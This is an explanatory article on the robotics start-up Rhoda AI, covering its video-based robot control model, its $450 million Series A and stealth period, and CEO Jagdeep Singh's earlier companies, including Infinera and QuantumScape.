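# Rhoda AI: its stealth period, its leadership under Jagdeep Singh and its $450 million Series A

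## What Rhoda AI is and the terms its launch used

Rhoda AI is a robotics company in Palo Alto, California, that develops AI models to control robots in factories and warehouses. Its chief executive and co-founder, Jagdeep Singh, had previously started several technology companies. On 10 March 2026, after what it described as 18 months in stealth, Rhoda AI issued a press release announcing FutureVision, the model that runs its robots, and a $450 million Series A funding round. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion the same day (Sriram, *Rhoda AI raises $450 million at $1.7 billion valuation*). Rhoda offers complete robot installations to manufacturers and logistics operators, and it expects to eventually license FutureVision to other companies for their own machines.

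In Koetsier's interview *Rhoda AI*, held after the launch, another co-founder, Andrew Wooten, explained why the company chose factories and warehouses as customers rather than households. He estimated that a household might pay $20,000 to $50,000 for a robot, while staffing a single workstation in a factory that runs three shifts can cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year. These figures come from a company selling robots, but the argument doesn't require them to be exact. Factories and warehouses also employ maintenance crews, and the tasks there vary within limits. At the time, Rhoda was buying industrial arms from another manufacturer and installing its model on them, while developing its own robot with a humanlike upper body on wheels.

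### Robots, policies and training data

Most factory robots are pre-programmed. An engineer specifies a trajectory, meaning a sequence of positions and speeds for each joint, and the arm repeats it all day. Wooten cited Fanuc's and KUKA's machines as examples, both companies being large manufacturers, and said such robots were practically the only ones that create economic value in factories at scale. They work well because everything around them stays the same. A fixture holds each part in the same place, and the arm goes there.

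A robot that repeats fixed movements can fail when its surroundings change. If a carton arrives a few centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. Objects differ in size, weight and stiffness, and a bag changes shape as the gripper lifts it. Glare or shadow can alter a camera's image of a part that has not moved. A shelf in a new position may block the arm's path. Twenty kinds of carton, ten positions and five lighting conditions make 1,000 combinations, too many for an engineer to write and test a separate program for each.

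Cameras solve part of this. Inbolt, a French start-up, sells vision systems for factory robots and, according to The Star's *How to make a robot better at its job?* (2026), helped a Detroit car plant become one of Stellantis's top performers. But locating a known part is easier than handling an unfamiliar one, and Rhoda aims at work where the materials and the order of steps also change.

For such work, researchers replace the fixed trajectory with a robot policy, a rule that takes the robot's current observations, such as camera images and joint positions, and returns the next movement. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but in recent robotics they usually train one on examples. These are often teleoperation data, recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. Each recording pairs camera images with the robot's movements, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar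 movements from similar images.

Someone has to make those recordings in real time, so an operator working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to produce 10,000 hours of data. Companies therefore sometimes collect data during public demonstrations. In October 2026, Faraday Future showed an $89,000 humanoid in a Brooklyn park under remote human control while its developers gathered data, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). A robot that moves fluently in a demonstration may be controlled by a person, which is why companies stress the word "autonomous" when no one is controlling it.

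Rhoda presents the vision-language-action model, or VLA, as its main rival. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a VLA as a policy that adapts a vision-language model, which is trained on images or video together with text, to generate robot actions. Pi-0 and GR00T N1 are examples. The vision-language model can already describe a picture and follow a written instruction, and the developer trains it further on robot data. Given a camera image and the instruction to put a bottle in a bin, the finished VLA produces the robot arm's movements.

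Wooten objects that the two kinds of training teach different things. Web images and text teach the model to recognise a bottle, but only the much smaller store of robot data teaches it to pick one up. *Video Generators are Robot Policies*, a paper by researchers at Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute, describes a related weakness. Policies that map images to movement struggle when scenes or behaviour differ from their training, and the supply of human demonstrations limits their performance. Both Wooten and the researchers were proposing video-based alternatives, so neither is a neutral judge of VLAs. Rhoda's alternative, the Direct Video Action model (DVA), predicts the next moments as video and converts the prediction into movement. It works in a closed loop, using new camera images to correct the plan after each short movement.

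According to TBPN Digest (2026), Singh said on launch day that Rhoda could adapt its model to a task with about ten hours of teleoperation data, compared with tens of thousands of hours for VLAs. The comparison needs care because Rhoda's ten hours cover one task and come after training on hundreds of millions of videos, whereas a large VLA data set usually covers many tasks. Wooten did claim that some VLAs had needed around 10,000 hours for one fairly simple task, but he did not name them.

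Learned policies have kept improving since the launch. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) describes a system from the Californian company Figure that applies learned skills to unfamiliar homes and objects. Reliability is harder to achieve. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that starting from the company's Cosmos 3 model raised success on RoboLab, a test of robot policies, from 28.1% to 36.8% with the same data and computing power. The better policy still failed more than 60% of the time. A factory that wants a part every two minutes needs a far lower failure rate, and the industry experts Sriram cited also named safety certification and cost as obstacles.

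### Funding rounds and valuations

Private companies usually raise money in rounds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, defines a funding round as raising money from investors on the same or similar terms within a set period (SEC, 2024). The seed round typically comes first and pays for product development and market research. Series A follows, often when a company has some initial customers and evidence that its idea works, and later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on. Investors in these lettered rounds usually receive preferred stock, which typically entitles them to payment before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes.

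The lead investor negotiates the price and terms and usually invests one of the largest amounts. Participants then invest on those terms. For example, when Genesis AI (2025), another robotics start-up, announced $105 million in funding, it said Eclipse and Khosla Ventures had co-led the round, "with participation from" Bpifrance and others. "Lead investor" is a trade term that does not appear in the SEC's glossary, and some companies and advisers use it more strictly than others.

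In a hypothetical company, the founders hold 9 million shares and a seed investor holds 1 million. For the Series A, a lead investor offers $1.2 million and two participants offer a combined $800,000, for a total of $2 million. Everyone agrees that the company is worth $8 million, but they must still settle whether that is the pre-money value, before the $2 million is added, or the post-money value, which includes it.

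| | $8 million is pre-money | $8 million is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $8 million | $6 million |
| New money | $2 million | $2 million |
| Value after the round | $10 million | $8 million |
| Price per share | $0.80 | $0.60 |
| New investors' share | 20% | 25% |
| Founders' share | 72% | 67.5% |
| Seed investor's share | 8% | 7.5% |

The share of the company sold is the new money divided by the post-money value. The founders held 90% before the round and sold none of their shares, but their percentage falls because the company issues new ones, an effect called dilution. The price per share is the value before the round divided by the 10 million existing shares, so "$8 million" gives the new investors a fifth of the company if it is the pre-money value and a quarter if it is the post-money value.

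This kind of valuation is the price negotiated for the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares in the company. It is not an offer to buy the whole business or a measure of how much cash the company has.

### Stealth

A company in stealth works and hires without announcing its product or funding, though it may still have a name, an office and a website. Founder Lodge's directory entry *Rhoda AI* (2026) quotes the notice that Rhoda used: "We're currently in stealth and working with select partners". In the same notice, Rhoda also invited people interested in hard problems to get in touch.

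Rivals are one reason to keep quiet. Rhoda's central idea was to train on internet video, which any well-funded competitor could also use, so an early announcement could have reduced its lead. A company in stealth can also approach specialists before others know which skills it is looking for, although they may be harder to persuade when it has no public record. Its trials with customers can fail in private, and it can put off making promises about a product that may never work. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda spent its first year and a half building a video model fast and accurate enough to control a robot, and for most of that time it would have had little to sell.

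This kind of secrecy rarely extends to investors, who examine a company before buying its shares and may know its founders long before the public does. Fortune (2026) reported that a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins first talked with the founder of Sail Research six months before the start-up left stealth with $80 million in seed and Series A funding. Kleiner Perkins led the investment.

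Recruits also learn a good deal about companies in stealth. A description of Rhoda on the recruiting site Clera puts its backing at more than $225 million, half of what the company announced in March 2026, and appears to predate the launch. The press knew of Rhoda before the launch too. Simplify's *Rhoda AI*, a profile in a jobs directory, reproduces a Forbes headline of 15 October 2025 about well-funded start-ups building humanoid robots "in stealth", with Rhoda and Genesis AI as the examples. Genesis had already announced its emergence from stealth on 1 July. "Stealth" describes how a company handles publicity, and outsiders do not always agree on when it ends.

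### Evidence on a private company

Rhoda is private, so unlike a listed company, it does not have to publish regular financial statements. An outsider has to assemble its history from documents written for other purposes.

The press release is good evidence of what Rhoda claimed and when. It includes the launch date, the size of the round and the names of investors, but no valuation or lead investor. Rhoda also wrote that it had completed a component-processing task in under two minutes per cycle without human intervention and had exceeded the customer's targets. These performance claims are harder to use as evidence because Rhoda named no customer and gave no count of attempts or failures. The industrial endorsement in the release came from Jens Wiese, a former Volkswagen Group executive whose firm, Leitmotif, invested in Rhoda.

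News reports can add facts that the company left out, as Reuters did with the $1.7 billion valuation, but they can also just repeat the company's release. The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026) follows Rhoda's text closely and attributes many of the technical claims to the company, so its agreement with the release is not independent confirmation. News reports can also introduce discrepancies. Sriram wrote that FutureVision repeats its cycle dozens of times per second, while Rhoda's own figure was once every few hundred milliseconds, or a few times per second. The developer's research paper or blog post is the better source for such technical details, and Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026) gives "multiple times per second".

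Investors and law firms can confirm that a deal took place and that they took part in it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini said on a page dated 10 March 2026 that it had advised Rhoda on the deal, and it named the lawyers. The page is much less useful for establishing who led the round, because it lists nine firms and the investor John Doerr as leaders, "among others". Simplify's summary of a Bloomberg report names only Premji Invest.

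Rhoda AI's *Product Manager, Rhoda Platform* (2026), a job advertisement posted on 16 June on the jobs board of its investor Prelude Ventures, describes a job opening the company's models to other hardware makers and working with its "first partners". This is evidence that Rhoda was hiring for its licensing plan three months after the launch, but it does not establish that any partner had signed or paid.

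Figures from company directories need the most caution and are best checked against a dated source, because directories mix information of different ages and often don't say where it came from. Simplify lists Rhoda's headquarters as San Jose and its total funding as $680 million. Clera lists Palo Alto, $225 million and 11 to 50 employees, while Built In's *Rhoda AI* lists 73 employees.

Securities filings carry more weight because companies are legally required to make them. A business that sells shares privately under certain SEC exemptions must submit a short notice, Form D, with its executives' names, the size of the offering and the date of the first sale. SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) says the notice is due within 15 days after the first sale, which occurs when the first investor is irrevocably committed by contract. SEC's *What is Form D?* explains that the notice then becomes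 public on EDGAR, the agency's filing system. A Form D can therefore reveal a round months before the company announces it. The form does not require a valuation or the investors' names. Some private sales also fall outside the exemptions that require a Form D, so a missing filing does not prove that no sale took place.

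## Jagdeep Singh's earlier companies, up to 2024

Jagdeep Singh has been starting technology companies in Silicon Valley since the early 1990s. Navin Chaddha of the venture firm Mayfield, a Rhoda board member, interviewed Singh when Rhoda launched and called it Singh's seventh company. Singh did not dispute the number, but he spoke of companies he had been "involved with", a looser phrase than "founded", and neither man listed them.

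University of Maryland's *Venture Adventure*, a 2020 alumni profile, names AirSoft, Lightera, OnFiber, Infinera and QuantumScape. Slush's *Jagdeep Singh* (2026), a conference biography, adds the display company Raxium, and Rhoda brings the total to seven. This list is reconstructed from the two biographies, and Raxium is the least certain entry because the business directory The Org's *Jagdeep Singh* lists him as its chairman. Singh also told the university that he ran a small incubator that tested scientific ideas and spun off companies, so he and Chaddha may have had a different list in mind.

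| Company | Founded | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirSoft | 1992 or 1993 | Software for wireless networks | Sold for $65 million |
| Lightera | 1998 | Optical switch | Sold to Ciena in 1999 for $500 million |
| OnFiber | 1999 | Fibre networks in cities | Sold to Qwest in 2006 for $107 million |
| Infinera | 2000 | Optical chips and network equipment | Listed in 2007, later sold to Nokia for $2.3 billion |
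| QuantumScape | 2010 | Lithium-metal batteries | Listed in 2020, still independent |
| Raxium | 2017 | Miniature displays | Sold to Google in 2022, reportedly for $1 billion |

### AirSoft, Lightera, OnFiber and Raxium

Singh was born in New Delhi to a diplomat's family and entered the University of Maryland at 15, according to Innovators Under 35's *Jagdeep Singh*. He graduated in computer science and economics in 1986, worked at Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems, and began a graduate programme in computer science at Stanford. He took leave midway through to start AirSoft, whose software improved the performance of wireless networks. After selling the company, he returned to finish his master's degree.

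Lightera developed the CoreDirector, a switch for fibre-optic networks. Telephone companies can send several signals down one glass fibre at once by giving each a different colour of light, a method called wavelength division multiplexing. Where fibres meet, a switch has to direct all those signals towards their destinations. The network equipment maker Ciena bought Lightera for $500 million when the company was about 18 months old. The price partly reflects the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when the sale took place.

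OnFiber did less well for its investors. It ran fibre networks in 23 metropolitan areas and listed Singh as its chief executive in an application to Missouri's utility regulator. Danny Bottoms was chief executive by May 2006, when Qwest, a telephone company, agreed to buy the business. OnFiber had raised nearly $146 million according to the technology writer Om Malik, or nearly $156 million according to Converge Digest, a trade publication. On either figure, Qwest paid about 70 cents for each dollar raised. Malik described the payment as stock, but Lightwave's *Qwest completes OnFiber acquisition* (2006), published when the deal closed, reports that it was cash.

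Raxium came much later, while Singh was running QuantumScape. It developed displays for augmented-reality headsets from microLEDs, microscopic light sources that each form part of the picture. MicroLED-Info, an industry site, dates the company to 2017. Google confirmed that it bought Raxium but did not give a price. Road to VR's *Google Acquires MicroLED Startup Raxium to Bolster AR Ambitions* attributes the $1 billion figure to The Information, and it remains unconfirmed.

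### Infinera

Singh, Drew Perkins and David Welch founded Infinera in 2000 as Zepton Networks. Like Lightera, it worked with signals of different colours, but it aimed to change how equipment makers produce and receive them.

Each colour needs a laser, a modulator to write data onto the beam and a detector to read it at the far end. A link with ten colours, each carrying 10 gigabits per second, moves 100 gigabits per second. It needs ten of each device, plus parts that merge the colours into one fibre and separate them again. If the devices are separate, the manufacturer has to package and align each one, and light escapes at the connections. A photonic integrated circuit puts many of them on one chip, much as an electronic chip combines transistors. Infinera made its circuits from indium phosphide, a semiconductor that can generate laser light, which silicon does very poorly.

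Infinera also made the chips itself, in a plant in Sunnyvale, California, and designed the equipment and software around them. Singh told Chaddha that he buys a component if the market offers one and builds it if the market doesn't, and that he often ends up building a whole system because some essential part is missing. He also considers systems bigger businesses than components. However, a chip plant costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so Infinera had to sell a lot of its own equipment to justify the expense. QuantumScape later developed its own process for making a ceramic part that it could not buy, and Rhoda is developing its own robot.

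The founders raised their first round in April 2001, as the telecommunications industry was entering a slump, and had a reported $86 million by that December. They kept the company in stealth until its first products appeared in 2004, although journalists had described the chip by 2002. Infinera listed on Nasdaq in 2007 and raised $182 million. The University of Maryland describes the offering as "valued over $1 billion", which must refer to the value of the company, since the offering raised less than a fifth of that.

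The Org says Singh left as chief executive in 2009, while the University of Maryland says 2010. Both dates fit a handover around the turn of the year. After he left, Infinera bought two other network equipment companies, Transmode in 2015 and Coriant in 2018. Nokia agreed to buy Infinera for $2.3 billion in June 2024 and completed the purchase in February 2025. Singh had not run the company for about 15 years by then, and the price also covered what his successors had added.

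### QuantumScape's battery

Singh told the University of Maryland that he got the idea for QuantumScape from driving a Tesla Roadster, an early electric sports car. He liked the car but thought the battery held it back. In 2010 he founded the company with Tim Holme and Fritz Prinz, a Stanford professor. Khosla Ventures invested the same year, according to the *QuantumScape* page on the venture firm's site.

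Most electric cars today use lithium-ion batteries. Charging one moves lithium ions out of the positive electrode (the cathode), through a liquid and a thin porous plastic separator, and into a negative electrode (the anode) made mainly of graphite. When the car drives, the ions return to the cathode and electrons flow through the circuit that powers the motor. Graphite is convenient because it holds lithium between its layers of carbon, but it adds weight and takes up space.

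QuantumScape leaves out the graphite. Its cell leaves the factory without an anode, and on the first charge lithium forms a layer of pure metal. This lets a smaller, lighter cell store the same amount of energy. However, lithium metal tends to grow needles called dendrites, which can pierce a plastic separator and short-circuit the cell. QuantumScape therefore uses a ceramic separator that lets ions through and blocks dendrites. "Solid-state" refers to this ceramic layer, though the cathode still contains an organic liquid.

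QuantumScape's first planned product, the QSE-5, is a cell that stores 21.6 watt-hours. Its energy density is 844 watt-hours per litre and 301 watt-hours per kilogram, which implies a weight of about 72 grams. A car with an 80-kilowatt-hour battery would need about 3,700 of these cells. To supply a car factory, the company has to make enormous quantities of the ceramic with very few flaws, because a dendrite can grow through a defect. A good prototype is little evidence that it can do this.

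### Volkswagen and the stock-market listing

Volkswagen began working with QuantumScape in 2012. In 2018 it invested $100 million and became the largest shareholder, and the two companies announced a joint venture to prepare for mass production. Volkswagen invested another $200 million in June 2020. Besides money, its support gave QuantumScape a future customer and a laboratory that could test its cells. Jens Wiese, an investor in Rhoda, is a former Volkswagen executive.

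QuantumScape went public by merging with Kensington Capital Acquisition, a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which is a shell that sells shares to the public and then looks for a private business to merge with. A SPAC's shareholders can ask for their money back if they don't like the merger. The Kensington merger closed on 25 November 2020, and QuantumScape received $1 billion from it and from investors including Volkswagen and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

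The University of Maryland's profile, written while the merger was pending, put QuantumScape's valuation at about $3 billion. In the last quarter of 2020, the company's market value briefly exceeded Ford's, although it had no commercial product or revenue. Investors were paying for factories that had not yet been built, so those who bought at the peak stood to lose money if there were delays.

QuantumScape kept raising money as its share price fell. It sold about $300 million of shares in August 2023. During 2025 it took in another $264.2 million by selling shares gradually at market prices, according to Reuters' *QS FY 2025 net loss attributable to common stockholders* (2026). The merger and these share sales together raised more than $1.5 billion. Reuters still described the company as having no revenue at the end of 2025, a year in which it lost $435.1 million.

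### Production dates

After the listing, QuantumScape told investors that its batteries would be ready for Volkswagen cars by 2024 or 2025. In 2022 Celina Mikolajczak, the executive in charge of expanding production, left after less than a year. LeVine reported in *An Executive Departure Rocks a Highly Touted Battery Maker* that the timetable suddenly looked less certain and that the shares fell sharply.

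By February 2024, Singh's stated target for high-volume production was 2026, according to CarSifu's *Battery maker QuantumScape names chip veteran as CEO* (2024), which carries a Bloomberg report. Five months later, QuantumScape and PowerCo, Volkswagen's battery subsidiary, announced an agreement for volume production with an initial goal of 40 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for about 500,000 cars with 80-kilowatt-hour batteries.

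The company did meet some smaller targets. It introduced its QSE-5 sample cells in October 2024 and began shipping an improved version in October 2025, when it also showed the cells powering a Ducati motorcycle. QuantumScape's *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Letter to Shareholders* (2026) reports that the company achieved all four of its goals for 2025. One was to install equipment for the Eagle Line, an automated pilot line in San Jose, which the company inaugurated on 4 February 2026 (QuantumScape, 2026). The company largely controlled these steps and could complete them within a year, whereas mass production also depends on carmakers and suppliers.

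The 2026 target for high-volume production has slipped. On its second-quarter earnings call, QuantumScape (2026) described the Eagle Line as a source of customer samples and a proving ground for future factories. Sivaram, the chief executive by then, said the core machines were running more than 90% of the time and that he aimed to double cell output in the second half of the year.

*QuantumScape (NYSE: QS) Narrows Q3 Loss* (Prior, 2026) reported that the company announced a larger line in October, with a capacity of 100 megawatt-hours a year. The line is due to start production in 2028 and will serve data centres, aerospace and defence rather than carmakers. Its output would supply batteries for about 1,250 cars a year, or one four-hundredth of PowerCo's initial goal. QuantumScape still hopes to reach gigawatt-hours through its manufacturing partners, but this small factory is the first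 with a start date.

### Where QuantumScape stands in late 2026

QuantumScape signed a multi-year development agreement with Honda in June 2026, and it works with two other large manufacturers besides Volkswagen. It also revised its agreement with PowerCo. On the second-quarter call, Sivaram described the new terms as milestones and payments for developing car batteries, larger cells and future technology. *QuantumScape Q2 2026 Update* (topsecretstocks, 2026), an investment newsletter, linked the revision to a fall in the shares.

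QuantumScape's finances have become more stable. Prior (2026), in *QuantumScape (NASDAQ: QS) Sits On $819M War Chest*, reports a net loss of $84.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, down from $105.8 million a year earlier, and customer billings of $9.8 million. The company held $819.8 million in cash and securities at the end of September. It spent about $60 million on operations and equipment during the quarter, and at that rate the money would last until early 2030. This agrees with management's forecast in its letter for the third quarter of 2025, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, that the cash would last through the end of the decade. Even so, Prior reports that the shares fell 26.5% in the month to 21 November.

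### The short seller, the lawsuits and the share award

On 15 April 2021 the hedge fund Scorpion Capital published a report that called QuantumScape a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders inflate the share price with misleading claims and then sell. Scorpion had shorted the shares, so it stood to profit if the report drove the price down.

QuantumScape has since responded to doubts about its cells with test data. QuantumScape (2024) said that its best prototype had completed more than 1,000 full charging cycles in PowerCo's laboratories and kept 95% of its energy. For a car that travels 500 kilometres on a charge, 1,000 cycles would amount to 500,000 kilometres. PowerCo had an interest in a good result because it belongs to QuantumScape's largest shareholder, but it also needed accurate results to decide whether to build factories around the technology. The result is hard to reconcile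 with the idea that the battery existed only to sell shares. However, it covers only the best prototype and does not settle whether the company's statements in 2020 were accurate.

Shareholders had sued in January 2021, three months before Scorpion's report. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, they alleged that QuantumScape had significantly overstated its battery's power, life and energy density, and that it was unlikely to succeed in moving to the multilayer cells that cars need. In January 2022 Judge William Orrick of the federal court in northern California rejected the defendants' request to dismiss the case, except for the claims over one of the challenged statements. That December he allowed the investors to sue as a group.

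The parties agreed to settle in June 2024 for $47.5 million, and the court gave final approval on 22 January 2025. The amount comes from *QuantumScape Corporation f/k/a Kensington Capital Acquisition Corp. Securities Class Action*, a page by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors. The settlement covered people who bought shares between 27 November 2020 and 14 April 2021, the day before Scorpion published.

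Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether QuantumScape had misled anyone. Orrick's refusal to dismiss it shows only that the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true, which was enough for the case to proceed. QuantumScape now ships multilayer cells, which undercuts the prediction about them, but the doubt about making them at the scale of the car industry has held up better.

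A separate Delaware case concerned the merger. Kensington's shareholders could either join QuantumScape or take their money back. Some later argued that the merger documents had misled them about QuantumScape's value and technology, and about how carefully Kensington's board had examined it. Robbins LLP's *QuantumScape Corporation Settlement*, a page by one of the shareholders' law firms, reports an $8.75 million recovery in July 2025. The two settlements total $56.25 million, roughly what QuantumScape's operations used in one quarter of 2026.

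Singh's pay as QuantumScape's chief executive also drew attention. He held an award of stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) worth up to $2.3 billion if the company met certain targets. One argument for such an award is that the executive earns it only by meeting the targets. The objection is that the possible payout is enormous and that a share price can soar before a product exists, as QuantumScape's did in 2020. Singh gave up the award when he stepped down. He probably gave up far less than $2.3 billion, because the shares were well below their peak and the maximum payout required the company to meet every target.

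### The handover to Siva Sivaram

Singh began planning his succession with the board in early 2023. QuantumScape wanted someone who had manufactured complex technology in large volumes, and in September it hired Siva Sivaram from the data-storage company Western Digital as its president. Sivaram became chief executive on 15 February 2024, and Singh remained chairman.

Singh told Bloomberg that a founder eventually has to take "a hard look at what you are good at". QuantumScape gave much the same reason in its announcement, and the circumstances support it, since the company had a promising prototype but, according to CarSifu, had gone through several manufacturing leaders without reaching volume production. The orderly search for a production specialist makes a sudden dismissal unlikely, though there may still have been frustration over delays.

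In 2020 Singh told the University of Maryland that getting the batteries into cars on the road would be "my exclusive focus" for many years. He stepped down as chief executive less than four years later, before any production car used the batteries. He was also chairman of Raxium during that period.

*QuantumScape appoints new directors, Chairman to retire* (2024) gave 31 December 2024 as Singh's last day as chairman. Dennis Segers, a semiconductor executive, succeeded him on 1 January 2025. Simply Wall St's *Quantumscape Corporation Announces Board Changes* (2024) describes Singh as retiring from the chairman's role, which leaves open the possibility that he kept an ordinary board seat. Rhoda's 18 months of stealth would have begun around September 2024, so Singh was apparently still QuantumScape's chairman when Rhoda started work. Prinz retired from QuantumScape's board in February 2026,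 with no disagreements, according to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

### Long projects and late products

Rhoda's investors could reasonably conclude from this history that Singh can finance difficult technology for a long time and assemble people who make it work. Infinera is the best overall evidence. Its founders raised money during an industry slump, spent about four years developing a new kind of chip and then sold it in working products. QuantumScape is even stronger evidence of his ability to keep a company financed, because investors funded it for more than a decade without seeing revenue, but it had taken its technology only as far as a pilot line. AirSoft and Lightera are weak evidence of endurance, since Singh sold both within a few years. OnFiber shows that he could raise a large sum, but its investors did not earn their money back.

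QuantumScape missed its 2024–2025 dates for Volkswagen and then the 2026 target that Singh gave as he was leaving. These are serious misses, but they come from one company working on a problem that battery researchers had failed to solve for decades. Delays also continued under Sivaram, a manufacturing specialist, which suggests that the difficulty of the technology contributed at least as much as Singh's optimism.

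Infinera stayed in stealth until it had something to sell, so it had few public deadlines to miss, and its record isn't evidence that Singh usually meets them. Rhoda also stayed in stealth until March 2026. Singh told the University of Maryland that battery chemistry moves more slowly than software. Rhoda can retrain a model far faster than QuantumScape can perfect a ceramic, but it also has to build robots and keep them working in other companies' factories.

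## Founding and stealth, 2024 to March 2026

Rhoda probably began work around September 2024. Its launch release contains no founding date, so this estimate counts back from 10 March 2026, when Rhoda AI announced that it had spent 18 months in stealth. Wooten described the same period to Koetsier as "the first year and a half at Rhoda", which implies that the company was in stealth from the start.

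Both figures are round, so the true date may be a few months earlier or later. The year is more certain, because a start in 2023 would mean more than 26 months of work before the launch, and a start in 2025 would mean little more than 14 at most. The directories Stock Analysis, Built In, Clera and Simplify all list 2024, but directories often copy the same company profile, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations. The date of incorporation could be different, because founders may work together for months before they register a company. Even a Form D filing would confirm only the year, since young companies report their year of incorporation on it but not the month.

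At the launch, Singh told Chaddha of Mayfield that he had started Rhoda for two reasons. First, robotics models still worked mainly in laboratory demonstrations, where conditions vary little, despite billions of dollars of investment. He believed a model would need an enormous amount of data to cope with a real workplace. Second, employers were struggling to fill jobs that people found dull, dirty or dangerous.

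He estimated that the United States spends $4 trillion to $5 trillion a year on manual labour, and agreed with people who think robotics may be the biggest market ever. The estimate is a poor guide to what Rhoda could sell, because it includes cleaning, cooking and building, which are outside the company's initial market, and because an employer has little reason to buy a robot that costs as much as the workers it replaces.

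Singh also told Chaddha that new companies create value only when they take an unconventional approach and turn out to be right. When someone tells him an idea will never work, he tries to set aside the discouragement and examine the objection. Rhoda's unconventional idea was to teach robots mainly from ordinary internet video, and Wooten credits it to Eric Ryan Chan, the company's chief scientist.

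There is little support for the report that Khosla Ventures incubated Rhoda, meaning that it helped create the company rather than just invest in it. Rhoda's launch release listed Khosla among nine investment firms and gave it no special role. Khosla had invested in QuantumScape in 2010, so it knew Singh well and could have been involved in Rhoda early, but even a very early investment would not amount to incubation. Singh thanked Chaddha for being "a critical part of both the company-building and the financing effort", but he did so in an interview published by Chaddha's firm, Mayfield, so the compliment doesn't establish that Mayfield incubated Rhoda either.

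### The five cofounders

Stock Analysis names Singh, Chan, Gordon Wetzstein, Andrew Wooten and Changan Chen as the five founders. This list is probably right, but the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others. In its launch release, Rhoda used the word "cofounder" only for Singh. Wooten called Chan "my co-founder" in his interview with Koetsier, and RAISE Summit's *Andrew Wooten*, a conference biography, identifies Wooten as a co-founder too.

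The evidence that Wetzstein and Chen are cofounders comes from two business directories, Stock Analysis and Kscope. Kscope's page calls for caution because it still contains sample material, including a claim of more than 10,000 customers and a generic product-launch news item. Its staff list is more believable, since the titles it gives Singh, Chan and Wooten match better sources. However, it doesn't mark Wooten as a cofounder, so it is either incomplete or uses a narrower definition. "Cofounder" has no fixed legal meaning, and a company can give the title to someone who joined after the founding.

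Chan is the chief science officer, though Wooten calls him chief scientist. He did his doctorate on generative models of 3D scenes and then worked as a generative model architect at World Labs, a start-up that builds AI models of 3D environments. Wetzstein is a professor at Stanford and heads its Computational Imaging Lab, which combines cameras and displays with the software that processes their images. Rhoda gave only his university positions in the release, but Kscope calls him a scientific adviser and cofounder.

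Kscope is the only source that lists Chen as chief research officer. He appears to be closely involved in the technical work, since he presented Rhoda's model with Chan and a colleague, Tongzhou Mu, on RoboPapers, a podcast about robotics research.

Wooten had been chief revenue officer at Crimson Education, which advises students on university applications. He led sales there as annual revenue passed $100 million. He has an MBA from Stanford. At Rhoda he is chief product officer and, according to RAISE Summit, leads product strategy and finance. His work includes choosing the first uses for the robots and making sure they solve a problem customers care about.

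Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda's cofounders came from AI research, which explains why they began with the model rather than the robot. Chan, Wetzstein and Chen do have that background, but Wooten and Singh do not. None of the five has a public record of building factory robots, so Rhoda had to find that experience elsewhere.

### From photographs to robot control

Wooten traces Rhoda's method to a problem Chan faced during his doctorate. To train a model to generate 3D scenes, researchers could simulate examples or record real places with special cameras. Chan thought neither method would produce enough variety, so he found a way to train the model on ordinary images. Robotics researchers had a similar choice between simulated data and recordings made with robots, and Chan proposed using internet video instead.

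Wooten did not name a paper, but his description fits *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), or EG3D, which Chan and Wetzstein wrote with several colleagues. They wanted a model that could generate a human face and show it from different angles. They trained it on about 70,000 photographs of faces, without any 3D scans.

EG3D is a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other. A generator produces images, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. EG3D's generator produces a 3D representation rather than the flat picture that a conventional generator produces. A renderer then calculates how the representation would look from a particular camera position, and the discriminator judges the resulting picture.

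The camera position changes from picture to picture during training. A face with a badly shaped nose might look convincing from the front but wrong from the side, and the discriminator could use that error to identify it as a fake. The generator therefore learns to produce plausible 3D shapes without being given any to copy.

Chan and his colleagues also had to make this fast. A cube with 256 points along each side contains about 16.8 million points, which is a lot to generate for every face. EG3D uses three flat 256-by-256 grids at right angles to one another, which together contain 196,608 points, about one eighty-fifth as many. To find the colour and density at a point in space, the model looks up its position on each grid, combines the three entries and passes the result to a small neural network. The renderer makes a fairly small image from these values, and another network enlarges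 it. These savings let the system generate images in real time.

In both face modeling and robotics, the training data leaves out something the model needs to learn. A photograph doesn't record depth directly, but depth affects how a face looks from different angles. A video doesn't record an object's weight or the friction between two surfaces, but both affect what happens in the next frame. If a model can accurately predict a video of someone lifting a full bottle, it has probably learned something useful about how full bottles move.

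Chan's experience with speed was also relevant because, Wooten said, most video models take about 30 seconds to generate a clip, which is far too slow for a robot that must react to a moving object. Rhoda's model runs twice as fast as real time, so it should predict the next half-second in about a quarter of a second.

The analogy has limits. EG3D's renderer follows known rules for how a 3D object appears to a camera, which push the generator towards consistent shapes. Rhoda's video model has to learn the rules of motion from examples, so it could predict something that looks right but is physically wrong. Wooten acknowledged a version of this problem when he described the physics in OpenAI's Sora videos as plausible but "not perfect". A small error that may not matter to someone watching a video can make a robot drop a part.

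Another difference is that EG3D needed the camera angle of each photograph, which software could estimate from the image. Most internet videos, however, show people and don't specify how a robot's joints should move to achieve the same result. Rhoda therefore still needs some robot data to convert its predictions into actions. Force is also hard to judge from video, because a light grip on a glass can look almost the same as a firm one.

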